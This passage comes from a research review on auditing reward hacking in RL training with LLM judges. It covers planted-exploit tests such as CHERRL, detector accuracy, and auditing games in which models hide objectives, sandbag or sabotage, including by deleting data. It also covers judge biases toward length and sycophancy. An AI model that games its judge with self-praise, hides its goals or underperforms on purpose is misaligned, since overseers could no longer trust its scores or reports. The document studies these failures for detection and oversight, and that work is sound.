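| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
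| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 22% → 54% | 61% → 61% |

Under the 3B judge, acceptance rose from 57% to 91%, while average accuracy never went above its starting point. The judge may not have caused this lack of progress, because the 0.5B policy also made no clear gain in a control run that rewarded only correct answers. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points in its control run, so its lack of progress under the judges does seem to come from their rewards. The share of wrong answers accepted rose in every row, which is more direct evidence of an exploit.

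One accepted answer comes from the last pairing, at update 57. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the task is to find the total. The policy correctly calculated that Peter drew 5 + 3 = 8 and Quincy drew 8 + 20 = 28. It then added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31 instead of 41, and the judge gave the answer a calibrated score of 0.82 out of 1.

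The correct total is 5 + 8 + 28 = 41. The policy's answer of 31 is what you get if you add 3 and 8 in the units column, write down the 1 and forget to carry the ten. The rest of the answer is fine. It takes the steps in a sensible order, names each person, shows its working and puts the result in the required place, with no padding, flattery or invented policy. Someone reading for style would pass it, as the judge did, because the error shows up only when you do the addition.

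Wang and an AI agent read 220 answers that the reference marked wrong and the judge had accepted, 20 from each of eleven pairings.

| First error in the answer | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong plan, such as a missing step or the wrong operation | 127 |
| Arithmetic slip | 54 |
| Number or relation misread from the problem | 28 |
| Correct after all, disputed or other | 11 |

Looking for padding, as earlier cases suggest doing, would not have helped either. Wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter than other wrong answers in all eleven pairings, averaging 124 tokens compared with 146 in one pairing.

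Comparing early answers with late ones could have been misleading, because a reader would immediately notice a change in format that wasn't what made the answers wrong. Under some judges, policies stopped using the required marker before the final number and, under one Llama judge, switched to a phrasing common in Llama models. This change also interfered with the grading program, which had relied on the marker. Even after a fix, a separate check found that 17 of 300 answers marked wrong were correct, so reading outputs also exposed errors in the supposed ground truth.

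If these judges had written critiques, they might have caught the mistake by redoing the sum. Even a critique that only stated that the total was right would have included a claim that anyone could check. Wang didn't test either possibility.

Most real tasks mix the two kinds of problem. A reader who stopped after spotting the reassurance in the late ibuprofen answer would have found the exploit but overlooked the missing warning, which takes some knowledge of the drugs to notice.

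### Which outputs to read, and how many

How many outputs an auditor needs to read depends on how common the exploit is. If a share *p* of outputs contains it and the auditor reads *n* of them at random, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance,

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

| Share of outputs with the exploit | Outputs to read for a 95% chance of seeing one |
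|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Reading 59 random answers gives almost the same chance of finding an exploit whether the training run produced ten thousand answers or a million. However, a single odd answer is easy to dismiss as a fluke. To have a 95% chance of seeing an exploit at least twice when it appears in 5% of answers, the auditor needs to read 93.

Rare exploits appear in training much sooner than an auditor finds them. With 16 answers per prompt, an exploit present in 1% of answers appears in about 15% of groups, and GRPO can reinforce it in each of those groups. Automated searches of the log can cover more outputs than a person can read.

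The formula assumes that the reader recognises the exploit on sight. If they recognise it only half the time, the number of outputs they need to read rises from 59 to 119. A reader who looked only at style would recognise almost none of Wang's wrong solutions, and reading more of them wouldn't help. Checking the sums would take longer per answer, but the reader would need far fewer answers. Late in training under the 3B judge, 91% of answers were accepted and 25% were correct, so at least 66% were both accepted and wrong. Checking three answers would give a 96% chance of finding one that was accepted but wrong.

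To show that the policy had learned to exploit such mistakes, the auditor would also need to check early answers, because by the same subtraction at least 24% of those were already wrong but accepted. Ideally, both samples would use the same prompts, so that a difference in topic isn't mistaken for an effect of training.

Reading the highest-scoring outputs can save a lot of work. Suppose 50 of 1,000 late answers contain an exploit, and 40 of those 50 are among the 100 highest-scoring. Because 40% of the top answers contain the exploit, reading six of them gives a 95% chance of seeing it. A random sample would need 59 answers for the same chance. But an exploit that lifts a terrible answer to a mediocre score won't appear near the top. And once nearly every answer gets full marks, as happened with the research ideas, choosing the highest-scoring ones is no better than choosing at random.

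Scores also vary because some prompts are easier than others. An auditor who reads the top-scoring answers from the whole log will mostly see good answers to easy questions. Comparing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to the same prompt avoids this, and GRPO also compares answers to the same prompt. A feature that appears in the high-scoring answers but not in the low-scoring ones is a candidate for a feature test.

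The reward curve can help in choosing when to sample outputs. Liu and colleagues' policy improved slowly for at least 700 updates before its scores rose sharply, so a sample from update 500 might have contained little that was suspicious. Reading answers from just before and just after a sharp rise is a good way to find out what changed. Not all of Wang's runs had such a clear signal; under the 7B judge, for example, acceptance of the 0.5B policy's answers rose by only 11 points.

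Estimating how common an exploit is still requires a random sample. If Liu and colleagues chose the 100 outputs they read at random, and all 100 used the refusal strategy, the strategy was probably in at least 97% of the policy's outputs. Sample size also limits what an auditor can conclude from finding no errors. Salimi and colleagues tested their final judge on 177 cases labelled by experts, and every idea it accepted deserved acceptance. But it accepted only 30% of the good ideas, or about 17 per run. A judge that was wrong in 16% of its acceptances would still have about a 5% chance of getting 17 right in a row. The researchers had also used the same 177 cases to refine the judge, so its error rate on new outputs could well be higher.

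## Tests in which an exploit was planted and had to be found

In an ordinary training run, nobody can check whether an auditor is right that the policy has learned to flatter its judge. True quality is unknown, the judge has several biases at once, and no one recorded when the problem began. Planting an exploit gives researchers a known answer to compare with the auditor's report. They choose a feature, arrange for it to earn points, and test whether an auditor who hasn't been told about it can find it and say when the policy learned it. Because they know what they planted, they can also count the exploits the auditor misses.

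### A clean judge plus a bonus

Wang, Hao and colleagues, who split a judge's score into quality, bias and noise, built a training environment called CHERRL for this purpose. It uses two copies of the same model, Qwen3.5-27B. The clean judge scores each answer against a rubric, from 0 to 1. The other copy only checks whether the answer contains one chosen feature. The policy's reward is

reward = clean score + α·*b*

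where *b* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and α is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main runs. Suppose the feature is self-praise. An answer to the ibuprofen question that includes the warning about lisinopril might have a clean score of 0.8 and earn 0.8. An answer without the warning might have a clean score of 0.4, but if it ends by calling itself a complete and careful response, it earns 0.9. GRPO then reinforces the worse answer. The researchers record both parts of the reward, so they can watch them separate.

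The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. On each dataset they planted four features, one per run: certain words, warm closing remarks, self-praise and a rigid structure. For the first feature, they used "empower" and related words on VerInstruct, and closings with "feel free" on HealthBench.

Six of the eight runs produced reward hacking. The exceptions were the runs that rewarded warm closings in VerInstruct and rigid structure in HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy rarely produced these features on those tasks, so the bonus had little to reinforce.

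Self-praise did the most damage. The starting model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The policies trained with the other two HealthBench exploits finished at 44.4 and 43.2, so they improved much less than the policy trained without a bonus. The damage might not have shown up on a general benchmark. The policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, against 33.3 for the policy trained without the bonus, but it scored higher on Arena-Hard, 10.5 against 8.5, perhaps because the model that judges Arena-Hard gives higher scores to some of the same features.

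### Dating the onset

To test whether an auditor can tell when hacking began, the researchers needed a definition of its *onset*. They used two signals:

- The *reward gap* is the average difference between the training reward and the clean score at a given step.
- *Prevalence* is the share of high-scoring answers that contain the feature, according to a fixed text-matching rule. High-scoring means a training reward of at least 0.99.

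The researchers averaged both signals over five steps and defined the onset as the first step at which both averages reached their thresholds. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried twelve combinations, with gaps of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 and prevalences of 15%, 20%, 25% or 30%. They used the most common onset as the reference and the earliest and latest as its range.

Under this definition, the onset marks when the exploit became common among the answers an auditor would be likely to read. It doesn't measure quality, which may have stopped improving earlier or later. The clean score cancels out of the reward gap, leaving half the share of answers that earned the bonus, so a gap of 0.10 means that one answer in five had the feature. The prevalence figure runs high because an answer with the feature needs a clean score of only 0.49 to count as high-scoring, compared with 0.99 for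 an answer without it.

| Dataset | Planted feature | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | "Empower" and related words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid structure | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |
| HealthBench | Warm closings | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | "Feel free" closings | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |

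### Why the policy exploited some features sooner

The odds ratio in the table measures how strongly each feature was associated with good answers (those with a clean score above 0.5) during the first 60 steps, before hacking began in any run.

odds ratio = odds of the feature in good answers / odds of the feature in other answers

If 10% of good answers praised themselves, the odds would be 10 to 90, or 0.11. If 17% of the other answers did, the odds would be 17 to 83, or 0.20. The odds ratio would be about 0.54, close to the figure for self-praise on VerInstruct.

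On both datasets, features with higher odds ratios had earlier onsets. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the way GRPO reinforces whole answers. A feature that tends to appear in good answers becomes more common as the policy improves, so more answers receive the bonus. Self-praise appeared more often in weak answers, so the clean part of the reward initially worked against it.

The evidence for this is weak. If the odds ratio were unrelated to onset, the three runs on each dataset would still fall in this order one time in six, and both sets would do so one time in 36. None of the ratios is much above 1, so the results mostly show that features associated with bad answers took longer to exploit. The ratios also depend on the period measured. Over the first 30 steps, the ratio was 1.01 for the rigid structure and 0.78 for "feel free", although the onset for "feel free" came 210 steps sooner.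 These two runs used different datasets, but the comparison suggests that something besides the odds ratio matters, perhaps how often the policy initially used each feature.

The onset for "feel free" also came earlier with a larger bonus, at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

Once an exploit was established, it usually spread quickly. At the standard bonus, the share of answers containing "feel free" rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, so an auditor who sampled answers every 50 steps could find the phrase uncommon in one sample and dominant in the next. The rigid structure took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the bonus. It was harder for the policy to write. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the structure 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

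The exploits that appear first may also be the ones that critiques most convincingly present as merits. This is an inference from the odds-ratio result, since the study didn't examine any critiques. A judge can easily defend a feature that often appears in good answers. "Invites follow-up questions" is a normal remark about a good medical answer, so critiques would probably include it before any hacking began, and an auditor would have little reason to notice it afterward. Self-praise is harder to defend, because a critique that credited an answer for calling itself excellent would look odd.

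The inference could fail for some kinds of self-praise. For example, a judge could write that a closing claim of success "confirms that it meets the requirements", much as o3-mini credited the heading about length in the advertising example.

### What the detectors saw

Wang and colleagues then gave automated detectors the logs from the six runs with hacking and asked when it began. Their own detector was an agent, a language model that could choose which steps to read, keep notes, and write programs to count things. The log it was given left out the clean score and the bonus.

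They compared it with two simpler monitors that used the same underlying model, Qwen3.5-plus. Each monitor assessed 16 evenly spaced steps separately, using three answers from each. Both monitors saw the policy's reasoning as well as its answers, and one also saw the rewards. The researchers also gave the agent's files to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on several models.

| Detector | Runs missed | Total error in the onset |
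|---|---|---|
| Researchers' agent | 0 of 6 | 120 steps |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 of 6 | 198 steps |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 0 of 6 | 269 steps |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 0 of 6 | 274 steps |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku | 0 of 6 | 420 steps |
| Monitor without rewards | 3 of 6 | 217 steps over the other three |
| Monitor with rewards | 3 of 6 | 300 steps over the other three |

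The agent's total error of 120 steps understates its accuracy. The rigid-structure run accounted for 82 of those steps, and the agent's estimate of 383 for that run was still inside the reference range. In the other runs, the agent was off by at most 16 steps.

Both monitors missed all three HealthBench runs. A medical answer that ends with "feel free to ask" doesn't look suspicious until an auditor sees that few answers ended that way at step 60 and most did at step 120. The monitors couldn't compare steps, but they also had no tools and read only 48 answers per run, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference between them and the auditor came from comparing steps.

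A test on programming tasks isolates the benefit of comparison better, although it compares different attempts instead of early and late ones. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) used 517 synthetic transcripts of coding sessions, just over half of which contained a planted reward hack. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read transcripts one at a time and 63% when it read them in groups of ten. The score is a macro F1, which penalises both missed hacks and false alarms, and random guessing on a balanced set would score about 50%. Detectors often cleared a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted the work. A judge's approval in a critique could reassure an auditor in the same way.

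CHERRL scored its detectors only on runs that contained hacking, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have missed nothing, and the rate of false alarms is unknown. The detectors also often mislabelled the hacks they found, and a developer who acted on a wrong label would penalise the wrong feature. CHERRL's agent labelled the "feel free" run "length inflation", although it cited the phrase as evidence. Another version of the agent identified when self-praise began on HealthBench to within one step but called it a format template.

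Some of those labels may be correct but count as mistakes because the answer key covers only the planted exploit. The clean judge is a language model with its own biases, and the answers could have grown longer because it scores longer answers higher. To check the clean judge, two of the researchers scored answers from 24 steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is close enough to show a large decline in quality, but the check could miss a modest bias.

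A person could copy the agent's method. In its successful searches, it sampled answers from across the run, picked a suspicious feature, counted how often the feature appeared at different steps, and then closely read answers from around the steps where the count rose. In an exploratory test, a version of the agent that used an older model compared little more than the first and last steps. It correctly reported hacking but dated the onset to step 631, the end of the run, while the reference onset was step 116.

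None of these detectors had access to critiques, so the study supports reading outputs over time but doesn't show whether critiques would have worked better or worse. CHERRL also couldn't easily supply realistic critiques. The clean judge has no information about the bonus, so its explanations can't account for it. The other judge's prompt names the feature, so its explanations would probably reveal it. In ordinary training, the biased judge also writes the critique, and its prompt doesn't identify the bias.

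### A policy trained to please reward models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted exploits in a policy and asked people to find them. They trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models. According to these documents, reward models make 52 systematic errors. For example, they give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor.

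The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, using a simulated reward model that made them, and held out the other five as a test. The model began to exploit those five as well, though it had never been rewarded for doing so, and it sometimes exploited new errors described in a prompt. It had therefore learned a general tendency to exploit the reward-model errors it had information about. The researchers also trained it not to disclose this tendency.

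Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. They had to explain its odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause. To succeed, a team had to trace the habit to reward-model errors and identify more than 90% of them.

| Team | Access | How it found the cause | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Examined the model's activations | 1.5 |
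| 2 | Weights and training data | Listed odd behaviours, wrote openings for the model's answers, then examined activations | 31 |
| 3 | The same, but without the main tool for interpreting activations | Wrote openings for the model's answers, then searched the training data | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

Writing the opening of the model's answer worked because the model then had to continue it. Team 3 used an opening in which the model seemed to be planning what not to mention. In a later test of that opening, 11% of the continuations mentioned reward models or training on human feedback, and 16% described specific behaviours such as adding chocolate to recipes. Such continuations gave the team words to search for in the data.

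All three successful teams solved the game by finding the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of one of the text collections they received. Most cases of reward hacking would have no such documents. For example, if a policy learns to pad its answers because padding earns points, there is no document describing that behavior. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that including the documents may have made the game unrealistically easy for teams with the data.

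Those teams also had about 10,000 answers from the top-scoring quarter of the reinforcement-learning data, much like the high-reward outputs that exposed exploits in other training runs. The answers alone didn't lead any team to the cause, although one answer contained two invented names that, by luck, also led Team 3 to the documents. The auditors noticed odd habits, such as the model often adding atomic numbers and national populations in parentheses. It added them because the documents said reward models rate such details highly, but some teams spent time searching the numbers for coded messages.

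Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. Without the data, it couldn't rule out that developers had simply trained the model to do each odd thing. No team could submit answers to the reward model to test whether chocolate or atomic numbers earned points.

### Later auditing contests

Researchers have since given the same game to AI auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved it 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. If attempts were independent, four would be enough to include a success about 43% of the time, so either the agents tended to fail in the same way or combining their findings lost some correct ones.

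In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how much the result depends on what the researchers plant and how they plant it. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate them, with ten guesses per model. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with conversation alone and 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the investigated model to continue as plain text.

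The agent could reliably find flattery through ordinary conversation, because the flattering model flattered people in most of its answers. Behaviours that appeared only in particular situations were harder to find. Success also depended on the training method. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

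In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models and 160 working hours to identify which were *sandbagging*, or scoring below their real ability on a test. The auditors classified only one model correctly. Most of their errors were false alarms. They flagged all three harmless models, whose odd habits had made them look suspicious, and missed one of the two that were sandbagging. When they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. The harmless habits that spread during training could also mislead someone reading a log.

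It is uncertain how far these success rates apply to exploits that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that researchers usually implant such behaviours through narrow training, and that it is unclear whether a tool that finds them would also help with behaviours that arise naturally. CHERRL is closer to ordinary reward hacking because its policies discovered the exploits themselves during training. But a single feature worth a fixed half point is still a simpler target than a judge's own mixture of biases.

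### Critiques against outputs

A limited search of papers published since June 2025 turned up no experiment that gave some auditors only the critiques from a training run and others only the outputs, then compared what each group found. The closest evidence comes from tests that compared short summaries of a model's behaviour with the full record.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, a summary and scores for each one, and an overall report on each model. The overall reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A researcher who had the same material and also read the highest-scoring conversations classified all five models correctly within two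 hours.

The individual summaries almost always flagged the sabotage, but the automated auditor lost this evidence when it combined thousands of them, many of which described milder misbehaviour. An auditor who asks a model to summarise a log of a million critiques could likewise lose the few that matter. It might be better to use individual critiques to choose which outputs to read.

Summaries can also narrow an investigation. In one condition, Sheshadri and colleagues gave agents 50 ready-made summaries of conversations with the target, with the option to read the full conversations. The agents' success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. They identified a tendency to defer to users who were wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found an excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often. One target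 grew more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and agents mistook this for flattery even though the summaries described the escalation directly.

These summaries are probably more useful than critiques for finding exploits, because a separate model wrote them while looking for misconduct, whereas a training judge writes its critique to explain the score it is giving. The judge that gave the late ibuprofen answer a 9 was not told to look for signs of an exploit, and whatever bias raised the score could also have shaped the critique.

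## Changing one feature at a time: length and sycophancy

Someone who reads the late ibuprofen answer will suspect at least two features of raising its score, the length and the reassurance. A feature test on that one answer gives a single difference in score. To estimate what a feature is usually worth, the auditor averages the differences over many pairs of answers:

effect = average of (score with the feature − score without it)

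Suppose an auditor lengthens five short health answers and gets these scores.

| What the longer version adds | Short | Long | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same advice again in other words | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| A list of everyday causes of headache | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| A closing summary | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Longer phrases throughout | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| The warning about lisinopril | 5 | 9 | +4 |

The average difference is 1.6 points, but the last answer became better as well as longer, so its 4-point difference doesn't measure length bias. Without that pair, the average is 1.0. The other four differences vary enough that a 95% confidence interval around their average runs from about −0.3 to 2.3, so the auditor needs more pairs before concluding that padding raises the score.

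Comparing the long answers in the log with the short ones doesn't isolate the effect of length, though it is easier than editing answers. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) calls this the naive method and explains that long answers may differ from short ones in many other ways, all of which get attributed to length. The problem is severe in a training log, because the long answers mostly come from late in the run, when the policy has changed in other respects too.

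The effect can also depend on which version the auditor starts from. Removing padding from late answers shows how much the padding adds to their score, while adding it to early answers shows how much the policy stood to gain by learning to pad. Reber and colleagues treat these as separate quantities and find that they can differ substantially.

### Rewriting changes more than the feature

Deleting a few sentences by hand is precise but slow, and it doesn't suit a feature such as tone, which runs through a whole answer. Researchers therefore often ask a language model to rewrite the answer, changing only the feature being tested. The model usually makes other changes too. GPT-4o, for instance, corrects typing errors without being asked.

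Reber and colleagues used this habit to show how a feature test can go wrong. They took film reviews that began with a vowel and put typing errors into some of the words, in one version 30% of them. A reward model scored each review. Whether a review begins with a vowel should make no difference to its score, so a sound test should find an effect of zero. One review came out like this:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typing errors | Reward |
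|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewritten to start with a consonant | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewritten again to start with a vowel | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which wrongly attributes the effect of the typing errors to the opening vowel. RATE, the method the paper is named after, compares the two rewrites instead. GPT-4o has corrected the typing errors in both, so the difference is zero. As the researchers added typing errors to more of the words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero, while the RATE estimate stayed close to it.

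The correction assumes that the rewriter's side effects are equally likely in both directions, and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of the feature. Changing length can break the first assumption, because a model asked to lengthen an answer may add facts, and a model asked to shorten one may drop them. Rewriting twice can't cancel this, because the extra facts appear only in the longer version. Telling the model to add only redundant words helps, but someone still has to read a sample of the rewrites to check that it did. Reber and colleagues accept that this check is a matter of judgement.

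Another drawback of rewriting twice is that it replaces the policy's padding with the rewriter's. If a model shortens the late ibuprofen answer and then expands it again, a phrase such as "you are not alone in this" may come back in different words, and a judge that gave points for the original phrase might give none for the new one. When an auditor suspects that the judge rewards a fixed phrase, deleting that phrase is the better test.

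### Subtracting the changes due to chance

A judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt, so a change after an edit could be due to chance unless the auditor knows how often verdicts change without one. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured that rate for seven language-model judges, five of them from 2026. Each judge saw 972 original comparisons twice and then 13,251 altered versions, in which one answer had, for example, extra padding, an invented citation or an emotional tone. The *excess* is the share of verdicts that changed after an alteration minus the share that changed when the judge saw the original again.

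For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 11 of every 100 verdicts when a note identified one of the two assistants as a software engineer, but it also changed 9 of every 100 when nothing was different. Chance could explain the excess of 2 as well. That note was a placebo for comparison with notes that assigned an assistant to a group that faces discrimination, and the 2026 judges reacted to those about as little. An auditor who tests padding could likewise use a rewrite of the same length as a placebo.

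The excess tends to be too small. Suppose chance changes 10 of 100 verdicts and the feature, acting independently, changes 20. On average, chance returns 2 of those 20 to the original verdict and changes 8 of the other 80. The auditor sees 26 changes, subtracts 10 and gets an excess of 16, not 20.

Across all twelve tests, the median 2026 judge had an average excess of 9.7 per 100, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o, from 2024, and 14.0 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. One of the tests works in reverse, ruining the reasoning in the better answer and counting the verdicts that stay the same when they should change. Results varied widely between features. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, two-thirds of the total came from three tests, one of emotional tone and two of invented citations. An auditor who suspects padding therefore needs the judge's result for padding, since its average reveals little about any one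 feature.

Judges that give scores need the same precaution. If repeated gradings of one answer have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two gradings has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Estimating an effect to within half a point then takes about 31 pairs, even if the feature changes the score by the same amount in every answer. Regrading each version several times reduces the number of pairs needed, but it can't show how much the effect varies between answers.

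### Length

Researchers have been suspicious of length since the first years of training on human preferences. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues found that longer answers accounted for much of the rise in reward during such training, and that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement. Later researchers questioned how much of this was bias. The literature review in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis in which longer answers won mainly because they contained more information, like the answer with the lisinopril warning in the example above.

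Reber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about reward models that output only a number. Across several leading models, the naive method estimated much larger effects of length than RATE did, and they suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive comparison. They also compared a popular reward model with a successor whose developers had tried to reduce its biases, including length bias. By the RATE estimate, the successor had improved less than it first seemed, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

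Comparing answers that people rated as equally good partly controls for quality. *AudioJudge* (2025) did this with models that judge spoken answers, and every model tended to prefer the longer of two tied answers. This is weaker evidence than an edited pair, since tied answers can still differ in content. The preference had little effect on how the judges ranked whole systems, because ties made up only about 20% of the data.

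*Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from content by testing pairs in which the longer answer was mostly filler and pairs in which the shorter answer was a complete answer cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that went only by length would prefer the longer answer in both kinds of pair, while one that judged by quality would prefer it only in the second. Claude came closest to judging by quality. It leaned slightly against the filler, with a bias of −0.12, and preferred the complete answer in 24 of the 25 truncated pairs (96%). All five judges could recognise a complete answer, though this is easy when the alternative breaks off after 40%.

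Lukassen and colleagues tested newer judges on 500 mathematics and science questions, each with a better and a worse answer. In separate tests, they padded one or the other with redundant sentences. The table gives the excess per 100 verdicts.

| Judge | Padding in the worse answer | Padding in the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 14 |
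| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 7 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while the 2026 judges penalised it. The first column alone would have hidden this penalty, which shows up only when the padding is in an answer that would otherwise win. When a judge penalises padding, padding the worse answer changes almost nothing, because that answer was already losing. CALM, the benchmark that supplied the material, pads only the worse answer, so a test that followed it exactly would have made the 2026 judges appear unaffected by padding.

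The figures in the second column may not reflect bias. GPT-4-Turbo wrote both answers to be correct and complete, with the worse one less clear and coherent. Padding also makes an answer less clear. For example, one padded solution opens with "The magazine, interestingly enough, is priced at exactly half the cost of the book." A judge that switches to the other answer after padding could well be right, but finding out would require people to read the same pairs.

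These results suggest that a policy trained against a current judge would gain little from obviously redundant sentences, but the judge could still reward length in a particular run. GPT-4-Turbo's padding wasn't optimized to raise the judge's score, whereas training reinforces whatever kind of padding does. The judges in these tests also compared pairs of answers and had instructions to ignore length. In the medical run described earlier, a strong judge applied a rubric to single answers, and the answers nearly tripled in length because the rubric mostly gave points for including things. An auditor of that run would have to test padding taken from the policy's own answers, using the same judge and rubric.

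### Sycophancy

Sycophancy includes both flattering users and agreeing with them, and the two need different tests. An auditor can delete flattery from an answer without changing the advice. Removing agreement is harder because it changes what the answer claims. If the user was wrong, the new version is also more accurate, so the difference between the judge's scores for the two versions reflects true quality as well as agreement.

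One way around this is to keep the answers fixed and change the user's stated belief. For example, one version of the prompt includes "I think ibuprofen is fine with my tablets" and the other includes "I think ibuprofen is a bad idea with my tablets". The judge scores the same two answers under both versions.

| Answer | User thinks it is fine | User thinks it is a bad idea |
|---|---|---|
| "Ibuprofen is fine" | 6 | 3 |
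| "Ibuprofen is not the best choice" | 6 | 8 |

Agreeing with the user raises the first answer's score by 3 points and the second's by 2, an average of 2.5. Each answer's accuracy is the same in both columns, so accuracy can't explain the difference. A small effect might still be legitimate, because a good answer to someone with a false belief should address that belief.

An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), found that answers in existing preference data were more likely to be preferred if they matched the user's views. Both people and the reward models trained on their preferences sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one. These results gave developers reason to suspect that preference training itself teaches sycophancy.

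There are few recent measurements of sycophancy in judges. Lukassen and colleagues ran two related tests, though neither measured flattery or agreement with the user. One test added a sentence after the answers claiming that between 60% and 90% of people preferred the worse answer. The 2026 judges had an excess of 1 to 6 per 100, compared with 15 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. So current judges seldom defer to a claimed majority, at least when they write an explanation before the verdict.

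The result was different for judges that write no text. The same researchers tested eight *typed decision models*, which return only a probability for each permitted answer. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B. Beyond chance, the claimed majority changed 6 of 100 verdicts for Qwen3.8-27B itself, and 26 and 27 for the two models built on it. The lack of a written explanation could explain the difference, but so could the extra training, the form of the request or the way the program reads the verdict, and the experiment can't separate them. Whatever the cause, an auditor who tested only Qwen3.8-27B would badly underestimate how much a claimed majority sways the decision models built on it.

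In the other test, GPT-4-Turbo rewrote answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The effects were some of the largest in the study, with an excess of 29 to 38 for the 2026 judges, almost entirely because they stopped favouring better answers once those had been made emotional. This doesn't show that the warmth of the late ibuprofen answer should have lowered its score. The figures pool all four tones, and one of the angry answers begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" The questions were also about mathematics and science, where emotion is out of place, unlike in a reply to a worried patient.

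The rewriting may have caused part of the effect as well. Some rewrites changed the verdict of almost every language-model judge, while others changed almost none. Either some items are hard for any judge, or some rewrites altered more than the tone. Lukassen and colleagues write that only human judgements of the same items could show which explanation is right.

### What critiques say about a feature that raises the score

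Testing whether critiques disclose the effect of length or flattery requires measuring the effect and reading the critiques from the same comparisons. Very few studies do both. Among the studies discussed here, only the padding test by Tapwal and colleagues, which used five small judges, does so for length, and no study seems to do so for flattery.

Under the plain prompt in that test, explanations that fitted the padding, such as praise for detail, were at least two and a half times as common as net shifts in verdict towards the padded summary. The judges often praised padding in comparisons it probably hadn't decided, so counting such praise would greatly overestimate how many verdicts the padding changed.

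Padding changed the wording of the judges' explanations even when the verdict stayed the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance in meaning from the explanation of the unpadded comparison was 0.14 to 0.18 with the plain prompt and 0.08 to 0.11 when judges had to take notes first. Some of this distance may be chance variation. Measuring how much is due to padding requires a baseline, as it does for verdicts, from having a judge explain an identical comparison twice.

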